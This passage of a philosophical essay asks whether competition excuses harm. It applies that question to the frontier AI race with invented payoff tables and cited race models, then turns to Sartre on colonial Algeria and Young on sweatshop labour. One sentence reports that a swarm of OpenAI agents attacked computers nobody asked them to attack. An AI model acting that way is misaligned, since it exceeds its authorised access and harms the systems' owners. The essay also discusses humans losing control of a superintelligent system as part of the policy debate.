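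Anthropic weakens its plea by saying in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Steinbeck's driver would have lost his job that afternoon if he had refused, whereas Anthropic gave up a promise because of a forecast. A company can sensibly plan ahead, and it might be unable to rewrite its policy calmly in the middle of a race. But the plea is only as good as the forecast, and Anthropic's own behaviour will help determine whether the forecast comes true.

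### Slowing down by no more than the lead

By September 2026 Amodei was arguing that the industry should go slower, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In effect, Amodei claimed that competition dictated the pace of development but did not claim that it kept Anthropic from admitting evaluators.

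The replies came within a day or two. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too, Hassabis agreed, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the outside auditors but warned against leaving control to a handful of companies. Altman then went further than Amodei on one point. Amodei had said that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and needed the government's help. Altman answered that the companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin, which left him less able to say that the law stood in the way. (OpenAI had recently paused some training itself.)

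*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If they slow by more, he warns, those projects could pull ahead, run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and then "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies". In the November essay he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

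Donald Trump opposed slowing down, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited by Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that he also called fear of AI a "hoax", and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "Nothing else would matter". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the proposal to slow down an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

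Trump needs the plea of compulsion less than Amodei does. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax has no wrong to excuse and needs only to claim that winning is good. Amodei thinks that developing AI quickly is dangerous but that stopping alone would be worse, so he needs the plea, and it has to be consistent with both claims.

### The race in numbers

Whether it fits depends on what each side gains and loses, as a simple game-theory model can show. Suppose two developers, A and B, each build either carefully or fast. The first to finish wins a prize worth 10 and the other gets nothing. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first, and if only one goes fast, that one finishes first. There is no risk of disaster if both build carefully. If one goes fast, there is a 20 per cent chance that its system causes a disaster, which destroys the prize and harms both equally.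 If both go fast, the chance rises to 30 per cent because each cuts more corners to stay level.

The numbers are invented, and the columns differ only in how bad the disaster is. Each entry is A's average result. For example, when A goes fast alone and a disaster means a loss of 10, A has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 10, an average of 6.

| What the two developers do | Disaster costs 10 | Disaster costs 20 | Disaster costs 50 |
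| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both careful | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A fast, B careful | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| A careful, B fast | −2 | −4 | −10 |
| Both fast | 0.5 | −2.5 | −11.5 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. If B is careful, A gets 6 by going fast and 5 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 0.5 by going fast and −2 by being careful. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 0.5 each, when they could have had 5 each by being careful. People usually have this game in mind when they say that rivals force their hand, and the plea is strong in this case.

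Even here the plea is stronger for some choices than for others. If B goes fast, A loses by being careful. If B is careful, A does well enough by being careful too, and going fast only raises A's payoff from 5 to 6 while lowering B's by 7. This second case resembles the choice of Marx's first mover, who was already making a shilling and wanted three. Both developers would gain from an agreement that bound them to be careful, so the plea excuses going fast without such an agreement but gives neither of them a reason to refuse one.

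The second column is an assurance game. If B is careful, A now gets 5 by being careful and only 4 by going fast. If B is fast, A still loses less by going fast. With these figures, going fast is A's better choice only if A thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that B will go fast. Anyone who pleads compulsion here is therefore making a claim about the rival's intentions and should give some evidence for it. "They are racing, so we must" can be correct even when A has partly caused the race, since B is watching A and making the same estimate.

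In the third column, A does worse by racing, whatever B does. If B races, both face a serious chance of ruin, and A raises that chance by racing too. An executive in this position who says that rivals forced his hand is mistaken about his own interest.

Going fast against a careful rival is the better choice as long as the harm from a disaster is below 15, one and a half times the prize. Against a fast rival, it is the better choice until the harm reaches 35. Both limits depend on how much danger speed adds. If the chance of disaster were 2 per cent when one developer went fast and 3 per cent when two did, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma until the harm was 24 times the prize. So someone can believe that a disaster would be enormous and still consistently plead compulsion, provided he thinks speed makes it only slightly more likely. Trump can argue this, but Amodei can do so only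 with difficulty, because his reason for slowing down is that speed adds a great deal of danger.

### Which game the executives describe

In its appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises to match careful rivals and to delay if it has to. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a developer does best by going fast when its rivals are careful. So either Anthropic thinks going fast would not benefit it in that case, or it has promised to act against its commercial interest. Either way, if its competitors turn out to be careful, it cannot claim that they forced it to go fast.

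The replies to Amodei's essay support the same conclusion, since the heads of several competing companies said that they wanted a slower pace, but they support it less strongly than they seem to. In a prisoner's dilemma each developer gains if the others slow down, so each has a reason to praise restraint and then go fast, and an executive who doesn't mean it can say the same things as one who does. Admitting evaluators who can see what happens in training is better evidence, because an executive who planned to cheat would have more to lose by it. According to thezvi, though, the companies have not given their evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

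Following the writer Scott Alexander, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Someone in either of the first two columns would say yes. Amodei has given three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first is a plea of compulsion. If the other two would be enough to keep him going without rivals, then rivals are not forcing his hand, and he should defend his conduct as right instead of saying he had no choice. He has also said, without mentioning competitors, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was impossible.

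### Formal models, and a Trojan horse

Researchers have worked on this kind of problem for more than a decade. In an early model, *Racing to the precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let teams choose any level of safety, with more safety meaning slower progress. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit this model with first formalising the race to the bottom in this field. In the model, teams under competitive pressure skimp on safety, and the danger grows when they know too much about one another's progress. A team that sees it is slightly behind knows that cutting safety a little might put it in front, and the team ahead can work this out too.

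That result is compatible with the assurance game, where more knowledge helps, because the two involve different kinds of knowledge. Knowing how close a rival is to finishing can tempt a developer to cut corners, while knowing that the rival is keeping its safeguards removes a reason to do so. A scheme that lets outsiders verify precautions without publishing progress might supply only the second kind. Amodei's evaluators are meant to check safety practices and report incidents, which is closer to such a scheme than to publishing each developer's progress.

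Roussel and colleagues, most of them philosophers at KU Leuven, build on the earlier model. In their version, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, which may be worse than losing to the other side. The researchers find four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat. In Safe Harmony, both pause voluntarily. These three correspond roughly to the columns above. In the fourth, Subversion, the leading state pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the state behind races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. This outcome cannot occur in the table, where A and B are equals, and it weakens the hope that a leader can end a race by setting an example.

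The New Indian Express's commentator thinks Amodei's essay describes Subversion, since it assumes that China will not stop and proposes to hold it back with export controls on chips. The commentator argues that such controls do not help in the Leuven model, because the trailing state stops racing only when it comes to fear catastrophe more. That conclusion seems too quick, because the gap between the two states also affects each state's chance of winning in the model. Denying the trailing state chips might therefore persuade it that racing is hopeless, but it might also make it more desperate.

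The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and its 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers who estimated how likely very bad outcomes are. Those surveys did not measure how much of the danger came from racing, which the argument depends on. Still, the model shows that the plea of compulsion holds only if losing the race is very bad for a state, the other side is close, and catastrophe is either unlikely or not much worse than defeat.

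Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has the simplest argument that these assumptions need checking. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) separates two claims that the word "race" combines: that many people are building AI very fast, and that going very fast is in their own interest. She compares the first to a room of chess champions playing hard when all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but winning at it earns them no prize. She also imagines several cities each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates, trying to get it in before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities pull theirs in is not a good enough reason to want the biggest horse in your own square.

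Grace cares about the distinction because people use the race to argue that they may move fast, even if that greatly harms others, and that trying to coordinate is pointless because the other side is certain to race. Both conclusions hold only if the incentives are those of a race, and the fact that people are racing does not establish that. Grace calls the contents of the horse an open question, so she has shown only that the third column is possible. An executive could reply that he has looked inside and is fairly sure there is treasure.

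### What defenders answer

Defenders of racing mostly reply that the table leaves out the harm of losing. Amodei and Bessent think losing to China would be a grave harm, but the table simply gives the loser nothing. Suppose the loser also suffers a harm of 10, as large as the prize. Being careful together is now worth nothing on average, because each side has an even chance of 10 and of −10. In the second column, going fast alone still brings 4, so the assurance game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. The third column, where going fast was never the better choice, becomes an assurance game. The plea gets stronger as losing gets worse, and this is probably the best argument its defenders have.

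*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts the assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argues that this is a reason not to race for it. Other states would keep up with gradual improvement, so the advantage would have to come from a sudden leap, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of the system. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as great a threat to the state that built it. A rival who saw such a leap coming would have reason to attack data centres before it happened. And a government that kept control of the system would hold so much power at home that democracy might not survive.

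Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. The figures can be used to test this. Suppose that defeat and disaster are equally terrible and each counts as a loss of 100. The result depends on what restraint means. In the table above, two careful developers still race, only more slowly, and one of them still wins. Katzke and Futerman mean a verified agreement under which neither state builds superintelligence.

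| What the two states do | Restraint means a slower race | Restraint means neither builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrained | −45 | 0 |
| A fast, B restrained | −12 | −12 |
| A restrained, B fast | −100 | −100 |
| Both fast | −61.5 | −61.5 |

If states agree only to slow the race, each does better by going fast whatever the other does, so the plea of compulsion is at its strongest. Katzke and Futerman claim that if states agree not to build superintelligence at all, each does best by keeping to the agreement as long as the other does. Neither then has to fear defeat, because nobody is left to win. So the more terrible someone thinks defeat would be, the more they should prefer a verified halt to a slower race. Amodei fears defeat a great deal but offers mainly the slower race, because he considers a halt infeasible. The main disagreement is therefore over verification. Katzke and Futerman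 are optimistic, arguing that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. The New Indian Express's commentator doubts it, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering users' questions.

Others doubt that losing would be so terrible, or that the race has an end. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind American ones. Wang says that unless the advantage is immediately decisive, the United States will lose any monopoly on superintelligence, as it did with the atomic bomb. Roggeveen points out that being first with the bomb mattered in the Second World War, but coming second mattered much less in the Cold War. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States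 should not simply stop, asks what it means to lead when one country may have the best model and the other more factories and robots. He also worries that a large American lead would make Beijing think its time to act was running out. If these writers are right, the harm from losing is small and the original table is the better guide.

Defenders can also object that there are more than two developers. In the assurance game, A should be careful if it is at least 60 per cent confident that B will be. If the payoffs are the same but A has four rivals, any of which could spoil the outcome by going fast, A must be at least 60 per cent confident that all four will be careful. That requires about 88 per cent confidence in each. This makes Anthropic's demand for strong evidence about all its competitors look more reasonable. The objection is weaker for states, because only two of them are close to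 the front.

The United States says it is ahead of China. A developer with a lead can give up some of it to take precautions before the question of compulsion comes up, which is the rule Amodei proposed in September. In November, as thezvi reports, he wrote that the United States had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to restrain China. Trump uses the same lead as a reason not to slow down. If the plea of compulsion fits either government, it fits Beijing's better, because the country behind has no lead to give up.

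## Sartre: compulsion that people made and keep up

The payoff tables for the AI race leave out how developers A and B came to be in their situation and whether either is working to keep it that way. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre made both questions central to his social theory, which he wrote while France was fighting the independence movement in its colony of Algeria.

Sartre became famous in the 1940s as an existentialist, arguing that people choose what they do at every moment and thereby choose who they are. Later he also accepted much of Marxism, which explains what people do largely by their economic conditions. In *Critique of Dialectical Reason* (1960), he tried to reconcile the two. As Bernard Harcourt explains in *Introduction to Sartre’s Critique of Dialectical Reason (1960)*, Sartre had to show how people can make history if history also makes them. Someone who holds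 both views can neither dismiss the plea of compulsion nor simply accept it.

### How free actions turn into constraints

Praxis is Sartre's word for purposeful human action that reshapes the conditions it starts from, such as a peasant clearing a wooded slope to grow food. The slope stays bare after the work is over, and whoever farms there next has to cope with it. Sartre's term for such results is the practico-inert, which covers the products of past action, including machines, institutions and prices, that now constrain people the way physical objects do.

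One of Sartre's examples, which McBride (1991) discusses at length in *Sartre and Problems in the Philosophy of Ecology*, is deforestation in China. For several thousand years, peasants cut down trees on fields and mountainsides as farming spread. The loosened soil clogged the great rivers, which repeatedly flooded the northern plain. Sartre writes that an enemy of mankind who wanted to persecute the people of the plain would have sent mercenaries to strip the mountains, but the peasants were their own enemy. He calls this counter-finality, meaning that many people's actions add up to a result that defeats their own purposes.

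The peasants have about as good an excuse as anyone could. Until recently they could not see that felling trees caused the floods, none of them gained from the floods, and a family that spared its own trees would have gone short of food without saving the plain. Sartre mentions that only a programme of replanting could have prevented the disaster. McBride takes this as a reason for hope, since people who caused a flood without meaning to can also work to prevent the next one.

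Rulers can run into counter-finality too. *Dialectic and History* (Banaji, 2021), a guide to the *Critique* first written in 1978, summarises Sartre's account of Spain under Philip II. The crown organised the mining, shipping and minting of precious metals and tried to keep them in Spain, but other people carried the metal across the border, each for their own reasons. As the amount of metal grew, prices rose and employers cut wages. Philip could not control the combined effect of so many separate dealings, and a policy meant to bring wealth helped to impoverish Spain and much of the Mediterranean.

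### Waiting for the 7.49

Counter-finality depends on people who act side by side without acting together. Sartre's example is a queue for a bus on the Place Saint-Germain in Paris. The people waiting don't speak and hardly look at one another. They all depend on the bus and share an interest in better service and a freeze on fares, but only the bus connects them. Each of them gets on and pays as anybody else would, so as passengers they are interchangeable. Sartre calls this relation seriality, and the people in it a series.

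A series can become a group that acts together, which Sartre calls a group-in-fusion. Harcourt quotes the philosopher Lisa Guenther, who imagines that the bus fails to arrive and the passengers begin to deal with the problem together. They might then found an association to campaign for better buses.

Competing firms are a series in Sartre's sense, since each adjusts to what the others charge and none decides for all of them. "If I don't, someone else will" accurately describes how a series looks to one of its members, but only until the members organise.

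Sartre's example of a competitor is a French industrialist of 1830 who cautiously introduces English machinery. In the passages that Banaji translates, rivals put pressure on him, as they do on the owners in Marx's example, and once the machinery is running he has to find new markets for its output. Sartre thinks we cannot say whether profit is the owner's goal or only his means of keeping the factory going. He even writes that it is capital "which is expressed through the mouths of capitalists".

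That is close to Marx's description of capitalists as personifications, and it supports nearly all of a mill owner's excuse. But Sartre adds that capitalists also sustain and produce capital through their own project of making a profit. For the owner, the machine is what Sartre calls an interest, which he has to serve but whose growth also benefits him. For the worker it is a destiny, in the form of low wages, unemployment or the loss of his skill.

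### Why wages were low in Algeria

Sartre's most detailed treatment of people who profit from a system that also binds them is his discussion of colonialism in the *Critique*, which readers have often overlooked, as a review in New Politics observes. *Racism and Colonialism as Praxis and Process* (1960) begins with a point in the settlers' favour. As a rule, a big landowner in Algeria did not force anyone to work for him. The population was growing, there was little industry, and hungry people came to him to ask for work. They undercut one another, and some proposed the lowest wage themselves. Wages depended on the state of the economy and population growth, and Sartre accepts that settlers could control these no more than Algerians could.

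He then asks why so many people had nothing to sell except their labour. He objects that sociologists of his time spoke of "pauperisation" as if poverty followed naturally when an industrial society met a farming one. The contact, he replies, consisted of General Bugeaud's soldiers and their massacres. Merchants backed by the army then imposed the French civil code, which broke up the tribes' forms of inheritance and transferred communal land to newcomers. Members of organised communities became a scattered crowd of landless labourers.

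The conquerors did not plan this as a way of getting cheap labour. According to Sartre, France had no settled idea of what to do with Algeria until about 1880, and considered both settlement and a penal colony. Then bankers, politicians such as Jules Ferry and writers such as Paul Leroy-Beaulieu promoted the colony as a source of profit, and they built their banks and shipping lines on the poverty that the conquest had left behind. They had to campaign for it because other French interests fiercely opposed colonial conquest, so French capitalists were not all compelled to act in the same way.

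The army stayed after its victory, which in Sartre's view had to be renewed every day. The troops did this by being constantly on display, without always having to fight. They treated the smallest gathering of Algerians as the beginning of a revolt, so the labourers remained too scattered to make demands together. Sartre concludes that low wages were therefore a necessity, but only because "an oppressive praxis had deliberately produced a situation which made the process necessary".

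The word "deliberately" is too strong for the first decades, given how undecided Sartre says the conquerors were. It suits the later period better, when people who knew the effects of the conquest set out to use them. Sartre gives no wage figures, so his argument depends on whether political power explains the poverty better than population growth does, and his best evidence that it does is the settlers' own behaviour.

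### What the settlers did to keep wages low

Settlers worked with allies in the French parliament and government, and with business groups in France, to block reform. When parliament passed a law that gave Muslims political rights, settlers kept it from taking effect, for example by rigging elections. If reformers proposed to redistribute land, settlers might turn the plan to their own advantage. They would have had little reason to do all this if they had believed that wages depended only on harvests and birth rates.

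Sartre explains why they did. Algerian produce sold in France because it cost less than the world price, and it cost less because labourers earned next to nothing. Either full rights for Algerians or independence would have ended this. An invented example shows how the settlers' position differed from an ordinary competitor's. Suppose a settler sells his crop for 100 francs, pays 30 in wages and 55 for everything else, and keeps 15. If he doubles the wage while his neighbours do not, he loses 15 and eventually goes bankrupt. If a law makes every settler pay 60, his neighbours can no longer undercut him, but he still loses 15 unless he raises his price, and then his French customers can buy elsewhere.

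The pottery owners in Marx's footnote wanted a law limiting hours because it would bind their rivals too. The settlers fought laws that would have bound all of them equally, so fear of one another's competition cannot fully explain their resistance. They could still plead that reform would have ruined them all. But accepting that plea would mean keeping Algerians on the edge of starvation so that a few landowners could stay in business, and the Algerians' loss is much greater than the one the landowners would avoid.

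Competition explains even less about the campaign against reform. A settler who gave nothing to the lobby would have saved money, sold his crop at the same price and still enjoyed whatever the lobby achieved, so market pressure alone would have tempted him to leave the work to others. Sartre writes that the settlers' violent groups helped more effective pressure groups to form *despite* competition among settlers. The violent groups also applied social rather than market pressure. They made any conciliation seem a terrible mistake, so a settler who favoured reform may have had to face his neighbours' anger.

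The settlers had thus defended a closed "economic world" that really did obey rigid laws. A settler who misjudged the market went bankrupt under rules that he and others like him had protected, his labourers lost their work, and some of their children died of malnutrition. Nobody had decided that any of this should happen. Sartre grants all of it and adds that "this is itself the goal". Employers who compete for workers normally push wages up, but in Algeria the army and the lobby allowed settlers to compete with one another without ever benefiting the people they employed.

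The plea of compulsion therefore does not excuse people who create a necessity, maintain it and profit from it. A settler who could not have raised wages on his own may have some excuse for what he paid on a given day, but not for helping to rig an election, and the more he did to maintain the conditions that kept wages down, the weaker his excuse for the wage. American law similarly denies the defence of duress to defendants who recklessly put themselves where threats were likely. The same reply applies to a company today that lobbies to preserve the pressure it complains of. But the argument applies to people only in proportion to their contribution, and a smallholder who hired two labourers and never voted contributed very little.

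### Bad faith

Sartre had attacked excuses long before he wrote about Algeria. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943) he describes bad faith, a way of lying to oneself in which a person hides from his own freedom, often by treating what he does as what he is. His best-known example is a café waiter whose movements are a little too quick and precise. He is playing at being a waiter, as if he were one in the way that a stone is a stone. Sartre points out that the waiter could stay in bed in the morning, even though he would be fired for it.

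The book leaves almost nobody an excuse. Sartre argues that a man called up for a war could desert or kill himself, so if he goes, he is as responsible for the war as if he had declared it. But if a conscript and a minister are equally responsible for a war, the theory cannot help anyone judge between their pleas. By the same standard, the Algerian who accepted a starvation wage chose it as freely as the settler chose to offer it.

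A narrower point survives, which McBride finds in Sartre's discussion of a hill that someone is expected to climb. The hill is real, but people can respond to it in several ways, so what looks like sheer necessity still involves a choice. An executive who says that the market decided is often describing a real constraint and leaving out his choice of how to respond to it. He may believe what he says, since people in bad faith deceive themselves first of all.

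The settlers' fear is a case of this. They said they had to use force because violent people surrounded them, and that Parisians who disagreed did not know the Arabs. Sartre describes their racism as violence presented as self-defence. The fear may have been real, because people who keep others hungry and powerless have good reason to expect an attack. But the settlers treated the danger as a fact about Algerians and left out their own part in producing it.

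Sartre overreaches when he turns to the rebellion. He writes that the rebel's violence was the colonialist's, and that "there was never any other". But rebels chose their targets, and some of them killed civilians. If the settlers' violence accounts for all of that, Sartre has given the rebels the excuse he refuses the settlers. He could defend a more modest claim, that because the rebels neither built the system nor profited from it, they have a better plea than the settlers, but they still have to answer for what they chose.

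### Blaming a series

When one blames "the settlers", it's harder to say who they are. Thomas Flynn's *Sartre and Marxist Existentialism* (1984) uses collective responsibility to test whether Sartre's existentialism is compatible with his Marxism. Existentialists hold individuals responsible for what they choose, while Marxists look for the social causes of those choices. Flynn argues that Sartre's early ethics of responsibility is consistent with his later social theory. He asks whether the later work allows anyone to assign responsibility to a social ensemble, meaning a whole collection of people such as a class.

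Sartre's distinction between a series and a group gives part of an answer. The settlers as a whole were a series, and a series makes no decisions. But some settlers formed groups that did, such as the lobbyists and the organisers of rigged elections, and the members of these groups share responsibility for what they did together. As Banaji explains, Sartre thinks of a class as a shifting mixture of groups and series, so a true statement about what a class did has to name the groups that did it. Settlers outside those groups are responsible for their own conduct, including the propaganda they repeated.

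Sartre sometimes makes a stronger claim than this. Writing about Nazi Germany, he says that people who accepted their leaders' murder of Jews became criminals themselves, because each had committed the crime "elsewhere and as an other". Taken literally, this is false, since someone who approves of a murder has not committed it. But as Sartre goes on to explain, a regime can use such approval to do worse, and this makes approval blameworthy in its own right. He also notes that every French person in Algeria, from the worker to the judge, earned more than in France because Muslims were poor. But a French bus driver in Algiers did not organise anything by receiving a higher wage, and it would be unfair to hold him as liable as the men who arranged the elections.

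### Is Algeria too easy a case?

Sartre expected readers to object that he had chosen "the most favourable example". Conquest is violent by definition, they could say, so of course he finds violence behind the colonial economy. In France, by contrast, workers signed contracts and no foreign army backed their employers.

Sartre answers that he wanted a simple example to show, against every kind of determinism, that history is needed to explain an economy. He claims the lesson also holds within a single country. He argues that the word "struggle" has meaning only if exploitation is more than a process that runs by itself, and somebody is sustaining it on purpose, even where the worker "freely" sells his labour.

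This is less convincing than the Algerian argument, because Sartre infers what owners in France must have been doing from what a word ought to mean. In Algeria he can point to the soldiers, the lobby and the stolen votes. His description of the industrialist of 1830 mentions rivals and a machine, but no campaign by the owner to keep up the compulsion. What owners did is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from one industry to the next. Anyone who wants to use his argument against a modern executive needs comparable evidence.

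Even where no foreign conquest was involved, some people have worked to keep others too weak to bargain. Writing in India in the late 1970s, Banaji compares Algeria with caste violence against dalit labourers, who are at the bottom of the caste system. He argues that this violence kept rural workers from organising, and so kept their labour cheap.

Sartre was also less demanding when he had more sympathy for the people in charge. In the unfinished second volume of the *Critique*, he discusses the Soviet Union in the late 1920s and early 1930s. According to McBride, he seems more reluctant there than anywhere else to allow that events could have gone differently on a large scale once the country was committed to revolutionary development. But Soviet leaders had made that commitment themselves and enforced what followed from it, so by the standard he applied to the settlers, they had no better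 claim to necessity.

### People who inherit a structure

By the 1930s most settlers had grown up in Algeria, where their parents or grandparents had settled, and had not fought in the conquest or drafted a land law. Sartre acknowledges this, writing that the settler's son and the Muslim's son are both children of the old violence, which shaped them before they could choose anything.

Sartre replies that an inherited practice lasts only if the heirs keep it up through what they do every day. An heir did not seize the land, but he decides whether to support the next rigged election. Harcourt quotes the philosopher Ronald Aronson, who admits that this view is hard to accept. It asks people to take responsibility for situations they did not create, and then "makes us responsible for what we do about them".

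Aronson's sentence contains two demands. It's easy to accept that heirs are responsible for what they do about a situation. It's harder to accept that they are responsible for the situation itself, which sounds like blaming a child for Bugeaud's massacres, unless "take responsibility" means only that they should help to put things right. Heirs also differ in how much they can do. Albert Camus, who grew up in a poor settler family in Algiers, had some room to act, but he suffered for using it. In 1939 he reported on hunger and miserable wages in the Kabylia region for a local newspaper. Early the next year the authorities shut down the newspaper's successor, which he edited, and he left for Paris.

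Sartre's argument gives the least guidance on people who inherit an advantage from the system and do nothing in particular to maintain it. A clerk's widow in Oran who lives on a colonial pension neither built the system nor lobbies for it, but she benefits from it. She needs no excuse, since it is hard to name anything she did wrong, but she may still owe something to the people whose poverty makes part of her comfort possible. Iris Marion Young, who borrowed the ideas of the practico-inert and seriality from Sartre, worked out what people in that position owe.

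## Young: a constrained agent can still be responsible

Iris Marion Young's counterpart to the widow in Oran is a shopper in Chicago who buys a cheap sweatshirt. Young, who taught political science at the University of Chicago, asked whether the shopper owes anything to the woman in Manila or Bangkok who sewed it. Young (2004) acknowledges in *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* that many people find the idea absurd, since the shopper did not cause the conditions in the factory and cannot change them. Young thinks the shopper is not to blame but still owes the woman something. Her reasons apply more strongly to people with real power, including those who say that competition left them no choice.

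### Who answers for a sweatshop

In the mid-1990s campaigners in the United States and Europe began handing out leaflets at Gap, Disney and Nike stores about the factories that supplied them. American students also joined the campaign. In the 1999–2000 academic year, groups on hundreds of campuses held rallies, occupied offices or went on hunger strike to get their universities to monitor the firms that made their sports kit. The factories employed mostly young women, commonly for at least ten hours a day, six days a week. Many paid less than the local minimum wage. Managers restricted talking and trips to the toilet, and workers who tried to form a union risked being beaten or fired.

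The brands at first replied, correctly, that they did not run the factories. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) describes the supply chain of the American department store J.C. Penney, using research by Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman. Penney bought clothes from an American importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a Philippine contractor, and the contractor hired small factories, some of which gave work to people sewing at home. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries.

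Young starts with the factories' owners and managers, because they lock the doors and threaten the organisers. They are likely to plead compulsion, saying that rivals constantly undercut them and that they can sell only at or below the world price. If they raised wages or put in ventilation, the exporter would order elsewhere, and the workers would have no jobs. This describes the position of the owner in Marx's example who keeps the old method after the price has fallen.

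Young finds "a good measure of truth" in this plea, because many such factories are close to insolvency. But she says the need to compete does not excuse sixteen-hour days, beatings or a refusal of bathroom breaks. She does not explain why. These practices can save money, since a longer day gets more out of the same machines and beating organisers keeps wages down. She is therefore best read as saying that they would be wrong even if the factory could not survive without them, because the workers lose so much more than the owner. On this reading, the plea may excuse a low wage or a hot workroom, but not violence or exhaustion. Some cases in between remain hard, such as an owner who could have afforded fire sprinklers in a good year and did not buy them.

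The usual remedy, as with working hours in Marx's day, is for the state to impose the same rules on every employer at once. Young accordingly blames the states that let sweatshops operate, especially where officials profit from them. Some governments of poor countries plead compulsion, as the owners do. They need jobs and exports and compete with other poor countries for investors, so they offer low taxes and special zones exempt from labour regulation. With little tax revenue, they hire few inspectors and pay them so badly that factories can easily bribe them. Lenders such as the International Monetary Fund press these governments to spend even less.

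Young also accepts this plea up to a point. She writes that some poor governments can cite these constraints "with some justification", but that there is "no excuse" for American governments that fail to enforce labour standards in their own garment industry. Both kinds of government tolerate the same abuses, but a rich one could stop them at much less cost.

The chain of excuses is now as long as the one Steinbeck's tenant followed from the tractor driver to "the East". The owner blames the exporter, the exporter blames the retailer, the retailer blames customers who want low prices, and the labour ministry blames the ministries of other countries. Each accurately describes part of the pressure. Young concludes that people all along the chain can bear a kind of responsibility that does not depend on finding the culprit.

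### Liability and political responsibility

Young calls the ordinary way of holding people responsible the liability model, under which an agent is liable for a harm if he caused it, acted voluntarily and knew enough about what he was doing. If he can show that someone coerced him, he is less responsible and may not be responsible at all. The plea of compulsion is an argument about liability, and Young thinks owners, managers and local officials remain liable despite it. She thinks the local firms that buy directly from an abusive factory are probably liable too, since they are likely to know about the abuse. She also suggests blaming decision-makers at the International Monetary Fund for the harsh conditions of its loans.

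Besides liability, Young recognizes political responsibility, the duty to join with others in changing an unjust structure. She takes the term from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who held that members of a nation are responsible for what their government does in their name, even if they did none of it. Young instead thinks people have this duty because their own actions help keep an unjust process going, and such a process can cross borders, as the clothing trade does.

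The contrasts in the table are Young's. The example, a fire that kills workers behind a locked factory door, is invented.

| | Liability for the fire | Political responsibility for the trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who bears it | The manager who locked the door and anyone who told him to, which tends to clear everyone else | Everyone whose actions keep the trade going, including the manager |
| What is wrong | A departure from normal practice | Normal practice itself, such as giving every order to the cheapest bidder |
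| Direction | Back to the fire, in order to punish or compensate | Ahead to the factories still operating |
| What it asks for | Definite acts, such as paying damages | A result, which people may pursue in different ways |
| How one meets it | Often alone | Only together with others |

In 2004, Young treated the need to act together as part of what sharing a responsibility means, but *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) lists it separately.

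Evidence of constraint affects liability and political responsibility differently. If a factory owner proves that he would have gone bankrupt by raising wages on his own, that counts against holding him liable for the low wage. It also shows what he and others have a political responsibility to try to change. He could join other owners in asking for a legal minimum wage, as the pottery owners in Marx's footnote did over working hours. He may be too frightened or exhausted to do much, but he cannot object that his rivals would undercut him, because the law would bind them too.

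Young has several reasons for limiting blame. In a trade with thousands of firms and millions of customers, nobody can trace which purchase led to which injury. Punishing a few owners also leaves the incentives in place, and Young expects that for each factory that closes, two more will open elsewhere. Blaming some people also tends to excuse everyone else. She criticises the philosopher Thomas Pogge for writing as though a small elite had designed the world economy and imposed it on the poor, because that excuses too many ordinary people. The opposite mistake is to blame everyone, which Arendt thought pointless: "Where all are guilty, nobody is" (quoted in Godoy 2013, *Reconceiving Responsibility*).

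Her last reason is that people who feel accused become defensive, look for someone else to accuse, and do nothing. This is the weakest of her reasons, as her own example shows. Barry and Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, point out that the campaigners blamed Nike loudly, which made it easier to mobilise ordinary customers. Nike's executives may well have resented this, but the campaigners wanted to put pressure on the company, and they didn't need the executives' goodwill for that. Gordon, in *Comments on Iris M. Young*, makes a related point, citing the philosopher Karl Jaspers: argument is useful but not enough, because people accept logic to the extent that it favours them.

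### How much each person owes

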